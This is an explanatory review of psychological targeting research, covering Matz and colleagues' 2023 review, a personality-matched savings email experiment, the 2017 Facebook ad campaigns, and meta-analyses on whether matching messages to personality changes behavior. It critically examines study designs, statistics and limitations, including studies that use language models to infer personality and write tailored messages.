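# Psychological targeting for personalized behavior change: the 2023 review by Sandra Matz and colleagues

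## What the review proposes

Psychological targeting means estimating people's psychological traits, often from data generated by their use of digital services, and then fitting messages or interventions to those traits. In this literature, an intervention is any deliberate attempt to change what people do, such as a reminder to save, an exercise app, a school program or a course of therapy. In August 2023, the psychologist Sandra Matz, of Columbia Business School, and seven co-authors published a review of the subject, *Personality Science in the Digital Age*, in the journal *Perspectives on Psychological Science*. Matz's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists the co-authors as E. Beck, O. Atherton, M. White, M. Kim, J. Rauthmann, D. Mroczek and T. Bogg. Matz had written her doctoral thesis on psychological fit in consumption, and in the year of the review she co-wrote an article on using psychological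 fit to encourage saving.

This account is based on the review's published abstract. Matz and colleagues observe that psychological assessments are increasingly available at large scale, which they see as a great opportunity for personality science to study and apply customized interventions. To organize this work, they propose classifying psychological targeting by how people design the intervention.

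### The trouble with the average person

Behavioral scientists usually give everyone the same treatment and check whether the group's average behavior changes. This can hide differences between people, as a research team described in *One Size Doesn’t Have to Fit All*, published in Behavioral Scientist. The team told participants to act in a "bold, talkative, outgoing, active, and assertive" way around other people for a week, and tracked their emotions by smartphone six times a day. Average well-being rose, so anyone who looked only at the average would have recommended the exercise to all of them. But the participants who were already extraverted had several benefits and no costs, while the more introverted ones gained least and reported tiredness, negative emotion and feeling inauthentic.

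Such cases may not all call for personalized treatment. The same article mentions that messages appealing to what people feel they ought to do worked on people low in impulsivity but backfired on people high in it. Messages about what others actually do showed no such split, so it may make sense to send those to everyone, which requires no profiling.

Still, some evidence suggests that fitting an intervention to its recipient often helps. *Vibe Interventions* (2026), a paper on letting users customize their own behavior-change tools, reports that in earlier research, tailored health messages and web-based interventions changed behavior more than untailored ones, though the effects varied by population, behavior and method of tailoring. That research counts many methods as tailoring, including individual feedback, so it only indirectly supports fitting interventions to personality.

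Knowing that people differ does not tell a designer which differences matter. In *Putting situational affordances in an intervention context*, Mertens, Thielmann and colleagues (2024) cite inconsistent findings. Extraversion and openness affected how much people gained from a gratitude exercise, but not from a mindfulness program. Highly conscientious people resisted one school-based intervention and did especially well in a clinical one. If a trait can help in one program and hinder in another, a designer cannot choose the right treatment from a personality profile alone.

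### Traits, questionnaires and digital footprints

A trait is a relatively stable pattern of thoughts, feelings and behavior. Most work on psychological targeting that concerns personality uses the Big Five, a set of five broad traits:

- openness, which covers curiosity, imagination and a liking for novelty;
- conscientiousness, the tendency to plan ahead, follow rules and pursue goals;
- extraversion, the tendency to be sociable, talkative and energetic;
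- agreeableness, which covers concern for others and respect for social norms;
- neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions.

Psychologists arrived at these five traits over decades of sorting the thousands of words that people use to describe one another. The resulting system, which Behavioral Scientist compares to the periodic table, classifies personality but does not in itself explain why people behave as they do. Each trait is a matter of degree. Most people are somewhere in the middle of the scale, and "an extravert" is shorthand for someone toward the upper end.

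Researchers usually measure the traits with questionnaires. In the very short Ten-Item Personality Inventory, people rate ten descriptions of themselves, two for each trait, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). Longer questionnaires are more reliable. In *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, Bailey, Matz and colleagues (2020) used answers to between 20 and 100 questions. But few people will answer 100 questions to get better-worded reminders from their bank, and this has long kept interventions that have to reach millions from using personality.

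Digital footprints, the records that people leave by using digital services, let researchers assess people who haven't filled in a questionnaire, though researchers still need questionnaires to get started. They first recruit people who both answer the questions and share their data. They then fit a statistical model that links the two, and apply it to people who have shared only their data. Li, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Active Users' Personality Based on Micro-Blogging Behaviors*, did the first two steps with 547 active users of a Chinese microblogging service. The users filled in a Big Five questionnaire, and the researchers turned their online records into 845 measures of behavior. They then fitted a model that related those measures to the questionnaire scores.

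Suppose that, in the group that gave both kinds of data, people who had clicked "Like" on pages about poetry and modern art tended to score high on openness. The model gives those Likes a positive weight. When a new user has liked both pages, the model adds up the weights and returns an above-average openness score, although the user hasn't answered any questions. The score is a statistical guess and could be wrong, since this user may have liked the pages to please a friend.

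A model can also pick up coincidences in the group used to build it, so researchers need to test it on people it has not seen. Youyou and colleagues, whose predictions Bailey and Matz used for 9,327 people, did this by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the sample into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, predicted the traits of people in the tenth, and repeated this until every part had had its turn. Their model was a LASSO regression, which shrinks the weights of uninformative Likes, many of them to zero. This matters when only a few of the many pages people can like help predict their traits.

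Since the review came out, the procedure has become very easy to carry out, because researchers have shown that they can skip fitting a model to questionnaire answers. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) gave the Facebook posts of 1,214 Italian users to two general-purpose language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each prompt contained one year of a person's posts, adjectives for the high and low end of each trait, and a request for five ratings from 1 to 7. The researchers ran each prompt ten times and averaged the answers. They used the questionnaires only afterward, as a check, and the agreement was modest, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.31 at best.

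### Two orders of design

Matz and her co-authors divide psychological targeting into "audience-to-content matching" and "content-to-audience matching", and write that the two approaches differ in how people design interventions. They do not define these names in the abstract. Either name could plausibly describe either process, so it is safer to describe the two possible orders of work without assigning the labels.

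A designer can start from a group of people by picking a trait, asking what people at each end of it care about, and writing something for them. In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) did this by asking the language model GPT-4 to write one smartwatch advertisement for people who are "open to new experiences and artistic" and another for people who are "down-to-earth and traditional". The first was about creativity, individual style and customizable watch faces, and the second was about quick access to health data, calls and payments, without complicated settings. Ten psychology graduate students read these and the study's other messages and identified the intended trait level every time.

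Despite the apparent fit, the more open of the 189 participants who compared the two advertisements showed no significantly greater preference for the one meant for them, and participants as a whole leaned toward the practical version. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model's text was artistic at the expense of the functions for which people buy a smartwatch. In a second study, they wrote the product's core features into the prompt and varied only the style, and matching effects then appeared for several traits and topics. A designer who starts from the group relies on an idea of what that group wants, and even an accurate idea can produce a worse message.

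Writing several versions of a message used to be the laborious part of this approach. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT could write influential personalized messages from one short prompt naming or describing the targeted trait, which makes much of that work unnecessary.

The other order starts from content that already exists and looks for the people it suits. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) contains a clear example. The researchers chose 10 advertisements from 1,552 political ones that Facebook had shown to users in the United Kingdom, and used a language model to score each text for its appeal to people high in openness. Participants, 440 in a first study and 804 in a repeat, rated the advertisements and answered an openness questionnaire. For every pairing of person and advertisement the researchers then computed

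matching = |z(openness of the person) − z(openness score of the advertisement)|

where z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. A person and an advertisement that both lie one standard deviation above average get a score of 0, a perfect match. If the person lies one standard deviation below average instead, the score is 2. Nobody had to write a new advertisement: it is enough to know where each person and each text falls on the same scale.

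Content in this sense can be a whole program. Mertens and colleagues studied FutureU, a three-week smartphone intervention in which users exchange scripted messages with a digitally aged picture of themselves. The aim is for users to identify more with their future selves. The researchers assigned 87 first-year students to the app and 89 to a control group that only set goals, and measured personality with HEXACO, a six-trait alternative to the Big Five. They predicted that conscientious, open and extraverted students would gain most, because the app requires daily use, presents new ideas and involves a kind of conversation. Instead, students who were more introverted or more agreeable gained most.

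This is a good argument for checking who responds before deciding whom to target, but a weaker guide to who should get the app. Mertens and colleagues could explain the result with the same theory that had led them to predict the opposite for extraversion, which suggests that the theory is still too loose to use for choosing an audience in advance. The sample was also small for this kind of question, and 88 percent of it were women, nearly all of them students of psychology or pedagogy. Anyone who tests enough traits will eventually find a group that seems to benefit just by chance, so a pattern like this needs to be tested in a new sample.

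Another limit of starting from content is that it can only distribute what somebody has already made. Gosetto and colleagues (2026) found that some game-like features of health apps appealed to nearly everyone, while others appealed mainly to people with particular traits. A developer can use such results to decide which features to show to whom. But if none of the features suits people low in conscientiousness, the developer has to start from that group and build something for them. In practice, developers probably alternate between starting from content and starting from the group more often than a classification implies.

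### What the classification is for

Matz and her co-authors want the scheme to bring together research on personalized interventions from political, educational, organizational, consumer, clinical and health psychology. These fields have studied much the same thing under different names. *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion*, an earlier article on consumers, lists tailoring, targeting, customizing and personalizing as terms for matching some aspect of an appeal to its recipient. The political advertisements and the FutureU app both raise the question of whether a match between an intervention and its audience found in one sample will hold in the next, and a health psychologist might learn something from how political researchers have handled it.

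Matz and colleagues also use the scheme to identify open research questions, and they discuss the ethics of psychological targeting in terms of privacy, self-determination (people's ability to make choices by their own judgment) and equity (fairness in who benefits and who is harmed or left out). They offer concrete guidelines to help researchers and practitioners keep such interventions in line with the interests of individuals and society. The classification does not predict which approach works better, or whether either works better than a good message sent to everyone. Its value depends on whether it helps people ask better questions, which is hard to judge from a summary.

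### A different starting point: the problem to be solved

Rebele, Koval and Smillie made a related proposal in *Personality-informed intervention design* (2021). Like Matz and her co-authors, they complain, in effect, that intervention research neglects personality, which they say often "divorces behavior from the people who need to enact it". But they classify behavior-change problems, whereas Matz and her co-authors classify ways of designing the solution. They argue that an intervention will work best when it targets the right psychological process for the participant's disposition and for how long the change has to last.

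The last condition is easy to overlook. One introvert may have to give a single speech while another wants to become more sociable for good. They may have identical trait scores and need the same behavior this week, but the speaker needs a way to act out of character for an hour, perhaps by rehearsing, while the other needs lasting habits. A technique that gets someone through a speech by sheer effort could be exhausting to use every day. Rebele and colleagues describe different forms of "trait regulation" for different problems, where the term roughly means managing how far one's behavior expresses one's usual traits.

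According to the summary in the newsletter of the European Journal of Personality, which published the paper by Rebele and colleagues, the fit between a person and a behavior can change. People express their traits to varying degrees over a day, depending on the situation and their state of mind, and sometimes they change more permanently. The summary also concludes that personality should guide the design of an intervention as well as show whom it suits. The approach that starts from existing content addresses only suitability when it finds the right users for an app. Writing an advertisement for people high in openness goes further, but Rebele and colleagues want the designer to do more than change the wording and to work out what prevents a particular person from adopting the behavior.

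The two proposals are compatible, since a designer could use the scheme of Rebele and colleagues to decide what kind of help is needed and then choose either order of design to produce it. Rauthmann, one of the review's authors, was also a guest editor of the special issue in which the earlier paper appeared. Neither scheme is a tested theory. Rebele and colleagues present theirs as propositions for others to evaluate, and they report no experiment of their own. Their view of personality does, however, point to a gap in targeting from digital footprints. A trait score computed from a year of posts describes how someone usually is, but that person may be different on the day an intervention has to reach them.

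## Building a matched intervention: a savings example

In *Leveraging Psychological Fit to Encourage Saving Behavior*, Matz, Gladstone and Farrokhnia (2023) tested whether emails written to suit people's personalities could help them save. They ran the experiment with 6,056 low-income users of SaverLife, a savings app run by an American nonprofit. They started with groups of people rather than existing content.

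### Sorting people into groups

The researchers first set a goal for participants, which was to save $100 within a month. According to Mikhail (2023), in *How 5 major personality traits can determine how much money you save*, the participants had less than $100 in savings at the start, so anyone who reached the goal would at least double their savings. A goal with an amount and a deadline is easy to check, but someone who saves $95 counts as a failure, just like someone who saves nothing.

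The next step was to measure the Big Five traits and express each score as a percentile. A person at the 86th percentile for conscientiousness scores higher than 86 percent of the comparison group. The comparison group matters because people who sign up for a savings app may be more conscientious than the general public, so an average user could look highly conscientious when compared with a national sample.

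The researchers then assigned each user to a group by the trait on which that user was most unusual, which is the one with the largest value of

distance from the middle = |percentile − 50|

Suppose a user scores at the 10th percentile for agreeableness and between the 29th and 71st for the other four traits. Agreeableness is 40 points from the middle and no other trait is more than 21 points away, so this user goes into the "low agreeableness" group. Another user, whose most extreme score is the 86th percentile for conscientiousness, goes into the "high conscientiousness" group. The rule produces ten groups, a high and a low one for each of the five traits.

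Few people are near the middle on all five traits, even though most are near the middle on any one. If the traits were independent of one another, only one person in 32, or about 3 percent, would have all five scores between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Half of all people would have at least one trait below about the 6th percentile or above about the 94th. So the rule gives a writer something distinctive to write about for almost everyone.

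Assigning people by their most extreme trait score will put some in a group that doesn't suit them, because all personality scores contain some error and the most extreme of five tends to be one that error has exaggerated. The rule also ignores each person's other four traits, so a user at the 10th percentile for agreeableness and the 88th for extraversion gets an email matched only to their low agreeableness. But the researchers needed only ten messages, instead of the 32 required to cover every combination of high and low on five traits.

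### Writing the messages and choosing the comparisons

All the messages had to encourage the same behavior, but the researchers varied the reason they gave for it. Both emails that Mikhail quotes announce a "Race to $100". The one for people low in extraversion presents saving as a way to pay for self-care and time alone. The one for people high in extraversion promises "a future full of great times with your friends". For people high in agreeableness, the reason to save was to protect their loved ones.

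The emails differ in tone as well as in the reason they give. The extraverts' version is more enthusiastic throughout, and it mentions that readers may not be able to meet their friends "right now", presumably because of the pandemic. If such an email works, it is hard to know whether that is because of the reason, the enthusiasm or the timing.

The researchers compared five conditions, or arms:

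| Arm | What people received | Who saved $100 in the month |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | A message for their own end of their most unusual trait | 11.4% of those who opened a message |
| Mismatched | A message for the opposite end of that trait | 7.85% of those who opened a message |
| Random | A randomly chosen message | 7.46% of those who opened a message |
| Standard | The app's usual message | 7.42% of those who opened a message |
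| No message | Nothing | 3.4% of the whole group |

Comparing the matched and no-message arms can show whether matched messages work better than no message, but most of the benefit could come from the reminder. Comparing matched with standard messages addresses this, since both groups get a reminder. But the matched messages were also new and may have been better written. The mismatched arm helps with this problem because it sends much the same texts to people they don't match. If the matched messages still do better, the most likely explanation is the fit between message and reader.

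SaverLife's *What happens when you personalize?* describes a later pilot at the app in which 50,000 members who were self-employed or owned a small business, or were considering either, received tailored emails, texts and articles, along with a $10,000 savings challenge. Engagement rose by 225 percent from the previous quarter, and the share of challenge participants who saved rose from 57 to 86 percent. SaverLife concludes that personalization worked, and it may have, but the chance of a reward could explain much of the increase. The account gives no figures for similar members who got the challenge without the tailoring, so readers can't separate the two effects.

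### Why the people who opened an email are a special group

Comparing the table's success rates for matched messages (11.4 percent) and no message (3.4 percent) gives a biased estimate of the messages' effect, because the first rate covers only people who opened an email, while the second covers everyone in the no-message group. People who open emails from a savings app are probably keener to save than people who ignore them. The no-message group contains both kinds of people, and nobody can tell which of them would have opened an email.

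Of the 4,852 people who were sent messages, 1,312 opened one, or 27 percent. Suppose that the emails have no effect at all, and that 8 percent of the people who open them would have saved $100 anyway, compared with 1.7 percent of everyone else. A group that gets no email then has a success rate of

0.27 × 8% + 0.73 × 1.7% = 3.4%

while the openers in every other group succeed 8 percent of the time. I.e. a completely useless email could produce a gap about as large as the actual one between the no-message group and the people who opened standard, random or mismatched messages.

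Comparing people who opened matched messages with people who opened other messages is fairer, but the subject lines also varied by trait, so they may have affected who opened the emails. A subject line about self-care might attract people with little interest in saving, which would make the matched message look worse than it is, or mostly people who were already determined to save, which would make it look better. *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, by Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), warns that researchers often distort their estimates without realizing it when they select participants on something the treatment could have changed. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that such a comparison generally involves different kinds of people in each arm, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the treatment.

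The usual solution is an intent-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to each arm, whether or not they opened anything. Ferreira and Tanni (2026), in *Why intention-to-treat matters*, explain that random assignment makes the groups comparable at the outset, and that regrouping people by what they did afterward can undo this. They add that the analysis measures the effect of prescribing a treatment rather than of taking it. The people running an app also need to know this effect, since they can send emails but can't make anyone read them. However, nearly three-quarters of the people in the message arms never opened an email, and including them dilutes any effect and makes it harder to detect.

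### How strong the evidence is

Matz, Gladstone and Farrokhnia report their results as odds ratios. The odds of success are the share of people who succeed divided by the share who fail. The odds were 11.4 / 88.6, or 0.129, for people who opened matched messages and 7.42 / 92.58, or 0.080, for people who opened standard messages. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.61, slightly larger than the ratio of the success rates, 1.54.

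In the intent-to-treat analysis, the odds ratio for matched messages was 1.46 (p = .059). An odds ratio of that size would raise the no-message group's success rate from 3.4 percent to about 4.9 percent. Among people who opened a message, the odds ratio was 1.61 for matched against standard messages (p = .076) and 1.52 for matched against mismatched ones (p = .126). The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the messages made no difference. None of these p-values is below .05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

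A p-value above .05 does not show that matching had no effect. Approximate 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the p-values, show the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the intent-to-treat result, the interval runs from just under 1 to about 2.2, where 1 means no effect. For matched against mismatched messages, it runs from about 0.9 to 2.6. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage for matched messages to a very large benefit. All three estimates favor matching, which is mildly encouraging, but less so than three separate studies would be, because the same matched group appears in each estimate.

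The percentages are based on a small number of people. If users opened messages at the same rate in all four message arms, each arm had about 328 openers. Roughly 37 openers reached the goal in the matched arm and 24 in the standard arm, so the apparent advantage is about 13 people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size, researchers would need around 840 openers per arm, which means emailing about 3,100 people per arm at the same open rate.

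The researchers also did not preregister the study, so they had not publicly committed to their hypotheses and analyses before seeing the results. This makes borderline p-values harder to interpret, because the study had several arms to compare and more than one way to decide which participants to count.

A much larger experiment shows how much such choices can matter. In *Can reminder emails compel Americans to save?*, Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1.9 million customers of an American bank to one of seven email campaigns or to no campaign. They preregistered the change in a customer's savings balance as their main outcome, along with several ways to limit the influence of extreme values. Under their primary method, the emails had no statistically significant effect on balances. When they limited the influence of the top and bottom 10 percent of values, the emails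 raised balances by a statistically significant $1.25 a month. Readers can weigh the second result because they know which analysis the researchers had put first, but they have no such record for the SaverLife experiment.

### Checking the projection

Matz, Gladstone and Farrokhnia project that matched messages could produce tens of thousands of additional savers for every million people. This looks too high because the difference of four percentage points between matched and standard messages applies only to people who open the email. Four percent of a million is 40,000, but at an open rate of 27 percent, a million emails reach about 270,000 readers, and four percent of those is about 11,000 people.

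Even this figure assumes that people open matched and standard emails equally often. The total could be higher if the matched subject lines led more people to open the email, or lower if they put people off. The figure also assumes that the true difference is four points, though it might be close to zero.

The bank experiment gives another reason for caution. Milkman and colleagues found that receiving a campaign raised the monthly chance of making a one-time savings deposit by an average of 0.05 percentage points, or about 500 more people per million. The best campaign raised it by 0.13 points. It would be surprising if replacing one email with a better-fitting one had around twenty times the average effect of sending emails.

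It is not impossible, because the two experiments differ in important ways. The bank's customers averaged $2,912 in savings, while the SaverLife users had very little and had joined an app designed to help them save. The outcomes also differed, since a one-time deposit of any size counted at the bank. Still, an organization deciding whether to pay for personality testing should probably plan for an effect well below the projection and run a larger trial before relying on any figure.

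The bank's most successful campaign used simple tailoring that required no personality data. Each week, it congratulated customers who had recently made a deposit and sent the others a reminder. Milkman and colleagues can't say whether the content made the difference, because this campaign also sent emails more often than most of the others. But a bank already has the deposit records needed for this approach, so it would make sense to compare it with personality-matched messages in a future experiment.

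### The survey behind the idea

The same paper includes a survey of 2,447 people in the United Kingdom, which asked whether people save more when their savings goals suit their personalities. The researchers had ratings of each goal on the same five traits as the people, and measured fit by the Euclidean distance between the two profiles:

distance = √[(O₁ − O₂)² + (C₁ − C₂)² + (E₁ − E₂)² + (A₁ − A₂)² + (N₁ − N₂)²]

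The letters stand for the Big Five traits, with 1 for the person and 2 for the goal. If someone differs from a goal by two points on extraversion and one on openness, and matches it on the other three traits, the distance is √(4 + 1), or about 2.2. A smaller distance means a better fit. Because the differences are squared, one large mismatch counts for more than several small ones.

Fit explained about 5 percent of the variance in how much people had saved when considered on its own, and about 1 percent after the researchers controlled for other characteristics. Mikhail reports only the larger figure, but the smaller one is a better guide to what fit might contribute. Even that 1 percent may not be an effect of fit, since people with more money may be freer to choose goals they like.

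The survey also supports the email experiment only indirectly. The survey used all five traits to measure how well people matched the goals they already had, while the experiment used one trait to assign each person a reason to save, so someone could match well on one measure and poorly on the other.

### What the savings paper leaves open

Matz, Gladstone and Farrokhnia say they don't know how long the effects last. A person could save $100 and spend it again within a month. In the bank experiment, the increase in one-time deposits was still detectable a month after the emails stopped, but was no longer statistically significant after two or three months. The effects of personality-matched emails might last longer if the emails give people a goal they care about, or they might fade once the emails no longer feel new.

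They also leave open how matching works. A matched email might make saving more attractive, hold the reader's attention for longer, or give the impression that the sender understands them. If matching works by holding attention, a well-designed generic email might do as well, but if people need a goal that suits them, it would make sense to help them choose one when they open an account.

The researchers also call for work on other populations and on moderators, the circumstances that strengthen or weaken an effect. Income is an obvious candidate, because someone with nothing left after paying the rent can't save $100, however well an email matches their personality. Milkman and colleagues tested whether effects differed by 37 customer characteristics, including age, income and account balance, and found no differences that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The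 bank didn't share personality data, so they couldn't test whether personality was an exception.

The last gap is that the ten-group rule is limited to the Big Five traits. The most useful trait for a savings message may be something narrower, such as how impulsive people are with money.

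## Testing whether matching adds anything

The savings experiment was too small to show whether a message that fits the reader's personality works better than a good message sent to everyone. A larger experiment could show this if researchers randomly assigned people to one message or the other and measured what they did. Ratings of persuasiveness are easier to collect, but someone can call an email persuasive and still save nothing. The generic message also has to be strong, because an organization that decides against matching can put that effort into improving the message everyone gets.

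Few experiments meet all of these conditions. Many compare matched messages only with mismatched ones, which can make matching look useful when it isn't.

### The harm a mismatched message can do

Suppose 8 percent of people act on a generic message, 8 percent on a matched one and 5 percent on a mismatched one. An experiment that compares only the matched and mismatched messages would show a three-point advantage for matching, even though the generic message works just as well and doesn't require anyone's profile.

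This can happen in practice. *Achieving Persuasion or Avoiding Resistance?* reports two experiments with American adults. In the first, with 689 participants, messages promoting volunteering became much less successful as they conflicted more with people's motives for volunteering. In the second, with 1,101 participants, messages that appealed to the wrong political values, such as conservative values when addressing liberals, did more harm than messages that appealed to the right ones did good.

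In *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern across 702 experimental studies of motivational matching (fitting messages to people's goals, values or needs). They report effects as correlations (r), where 0 means that the matched message did no better than the comparison. The average was .30 when the comparison message conflicted with the recipient's motives and .17 when it was generic. These averages come from different sets of studies, which may differ in other ways. But it makes sense that generic messages are harder to beat, since they are usually written for the average person and so already suit many readers. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues point out that if matching helps mainly by avoiding bad matches, a single generic message might achieve much the same at a lower cost.

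A mismatch in personality may be milder than a mismatch in values. An introvert who reads about saving up for parties may be bored but has little reason to object. In the savings experiment, people who opened mismatched emails did about as well as people who opened standard ones.

### The Facebook experiments of 2017

The best-known evidence for psychological targeting comes from Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. They ran three advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people, and reported that matched ads drew up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases.

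Facebook let advertisers select people by their Likes but not by their personality. The researchers used a database of users' Likes and questionnaire scores to calculate the average trait scores of the people who liked each page, then chose pages with extreme averages. For example, people who liked "Stargate" or "Computers" were probably introverted, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" were probably extraverted.

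The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women. Some ads were meant for introverts and others for extraverts, and each audience saw both kinds. The campaign reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. The counts give the following rates:

| Audience | Purchases per million people reached, ads for introverts | Purchases per million people reached, ads for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
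| Introverts | 159 | 81 |
| Extraverts | 114 | 144 |

Matched ads led to 151 purchases per million people and mismatched ads to 98, a difference of 54 percent. There was no such difference in clicks. But judging by the table, showing everyone the ads for introverts would have led to about 136 purchases per million, so matching beat the better set of ads by only about 11 percent. All of that gain comes from extraverts, who made 117 purchases after seeing the ads for extraverts and 90 after seeing the ads for introverts. This difference is not statistically significant (p is about .10).

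The second campaign advertised a crossword app to people high or low in openness. It reached 84,176 people, and 500 installed the app. Compared with mismatched ads, matched ads raised the odds of a click by 38 percent and the odds of an install by 31 percent. Among people low in openness, 0.96 percent installed the app after seeing matched ads and 0.41 percent after seeing mismatched ones. People high in openness were slightly more likely to install it after seeing mismatched ads (0.54 percent) than matched ones (0.48 percent), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Showing everyone the ads for people low in openness would probably have worked at least as well as matching.

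Only the third campaign included a generic ad. A game company already advertised a puzzle game to people who liked similar games, and the researchers found that this audience was fairly introverted. The company promised "intense action" in its standard ad, while the researchers wrote an ad about winding down with a puzzle after a hard day. Their ad got 30 percent more clicks and about 15 percent more installs, or roughly 500 extra per million people reached.

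That is a useful gain for an advertiser, but the new ad may have been better for everyone. Matz and colleagues report additional analyses suggesting that general appeal does not fully explain the result. Showing both ads to an extraverted audience as well would have tested this more directly.

### Who saw which ad

Gordon, Johnson and Eckles (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that the researchers had not randomly assigned users to ads. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software then shows each ad to the people in that audience who are predicted to be most likely to respond.

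Suppose, for example, that frequent online shoppers make 300 purchases per million people and everyone else makes 50, whichever ad they see. If the software shows one ad to a group in which 40 percent are frequent shoppers, that group will make 150 purchases per million people. If only 20 percent of the group that sees the other ad are frequent shoppers, that group will make 100. The first ad will appear 50 percent better, although the two are equally good.

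In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the researchers agreed that such software could threaten field studies in general, but argued that it was unlikely to explain their pattern of results. The beauty campaign gives this view some support, because each set of ads did better in the audience it was meant for. If the software had found better customers for one set of ads, that set should have sold more in both audiences. To produce the observed results without any effect of matching, the software would have had to favor different ads in different audiences. This is possible, since it may learn separately for each combination of ad and audience, but it requires more assumptions.

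The game campaign is more vulnerable to the objection because it had only one audience, so the result could have arisen simply because one ad was shown to better potential customers. Unfortunately, this is also the only campaign with a generic ad. The group sizes are another reason for caution. In the crossword campaign, 18,210 people low in openness saw the ads meant for them, but only 8,926 saw the other ads. An even random split would have produced groups of similar size, although different budgets could also have caused the imbalance.

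Advertising platforms' own tools for comparing ads do not necessarily solve the problem. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) explains that these tools can show different ads to different kinds of people. It still recommends them to advertisers who only want to predict which ad will do best on the same platform with the same settings. But a psychologist testing whether matching works has to separate the effect of an ad's text from the effect of its audience.

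Sharp and colleagues made a more basic criticism, arguing that the experiments refute the effectiveness of psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) responded in *Reply to Sharp et al* that the effects are robust. How impressive the results look depends partly on the measure. The beauty retailer paid £7.80 to £8.32 in advertising for each purchase with matched ads and £10.41 to £15.93 with mismatched ones, a difference that matters a great deal to a business. But even the matched ads led only about one person in 6,600 to buy anything. A public health agency that needs much of the population to change its behavior would get little from an effect that small.

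### Two meta-analyses and their different questions

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so it is less affected by the problems of any one campaign. Two large meta-analyses seem to have conflicting results about matching.

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues combined 5,251 effects from studies with 206,482 participants. When they compared matched messages directly with other messages, the average effect was .21 for attitudes, .19 for intentions, .08 for self-reported behavior, and .18 for observed behavior. They found little evidence that selective publication had inflated the averages.

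An r of .18 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.9, much larger than the 1.15 for installs in the game campaign. One likely reason is that study participants read the message, while many people scrolling through Facebook hardly notice an ad. Nearly two-thirds of the studies used students. The effects were smaller for health than for consumer products, fell below .10 among patients and people at risk of a health condition, and declined over time.

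The results also varied a lot. For observed behavior, the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from -.26 to .56, so matching could backfire even though it helps on average.

Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026), in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, reached a much more negative conclusion from 41 studies in marketing, psychology and computer science. They found that digital footprints predict only about 5 percent of the variance in personality, and that tailoring messages to personality has a negligible effect on behavior. Once they accounted for flaws in the studies' design and evaluation, the effect of the whole process, from footprint to behavior, was close to zero.

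Both could be right, because they address different questions. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues ask whether a message persuades better when it fits a person's motives. In many of the studies they analyzed, researchers had measured the motive or had just created it, for example by having participants think about safety before reading a message about safety. The average effect was .22 when researchers created the motive and .17 when they measured it. Perla and colleagues ask whether a company that has only someone's data can guess their personality and use the guess to change their behavior, which is closer to what most people mean by psychological targeting. The meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues is more relevant to, say, a clinic that can ask patients why they want to quit smoking.

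A third meta-analysis, *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025), combined 53 advertising experiments and defined personalization more broadly. Randhawa reports in *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study* that personalized ads had a small advantage, which did not depend on people's age or gender. Matching ads to personality could still have a negligible effect, since ads can also be personalized in other ways.

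### What inaccurate trait estimates cost

If digital footprints predict 5 percent of the variance in a trait, the correlation between the estimated and the true trait is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22. Marengo and colleagues found similarly modest agreement for language models.

Suppose that a matched message improves the outcome by 0.10 standard deviations for each standard deviation by which the reader's true trait differs from the average. Someone whose estimated extraversion is one standard deviation above average is, on average, only 0.22 standard deviations above average in reality. In a simple linear model, the benefit per standard deviation of the estimate is therefore

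0.22 × 0.10 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

Using estimated traits instead of true ones therefore removes almost four-fifths of an already small benefit. An experiment with estimated traits would also need about 20 times as many participants to detect the effect, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

The errors matter even more if mismatched messages do harm. Suppose a company sends one message to everyone whose estimated trait is above average and another to everyone else. If the true and estimated traits are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.22, about 57 percent of people would get the right message, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss, and the other 43 percent would get the wrong one. If a mismatch does as much harm as a match does good, the average benefit is only 14 percent of what perfect sorting would achieve. If a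 mismatch does a third more harm than a match does good, the effects cancel out, and the company would do just as well sending everyone a neutral message.

A company can reduce the errors by targeting only people with extreme estimates. Someone whose estimate is two standard deviations above average has about a 68 percent chance of really being above average. But only about 5 percent of people have estimates that far from the average in either direction, so everyone else would still need a generic message.

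Matz, Kosinski and colleagues argued in 2017 that their results were conservative because they had used a single Like per person rather than a full history. More accurate personality estimates would help, but it's hard to say how accurate they can get. Perla and colleagues found that reported accuracy depended mainly on a study's rigor rather than on the type of model or data, so some of the higher figures may come from weak tests.

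### Messages written by language models

In ChatGPT experiments with 1,788 participants in total, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) compared personalized messages with messages that were not personalized. The personalized messages had an advantage for both consumer products and political appeals on climate action. They also had an advantage when the researchers matched them to political ideology or moral values instead of personality.

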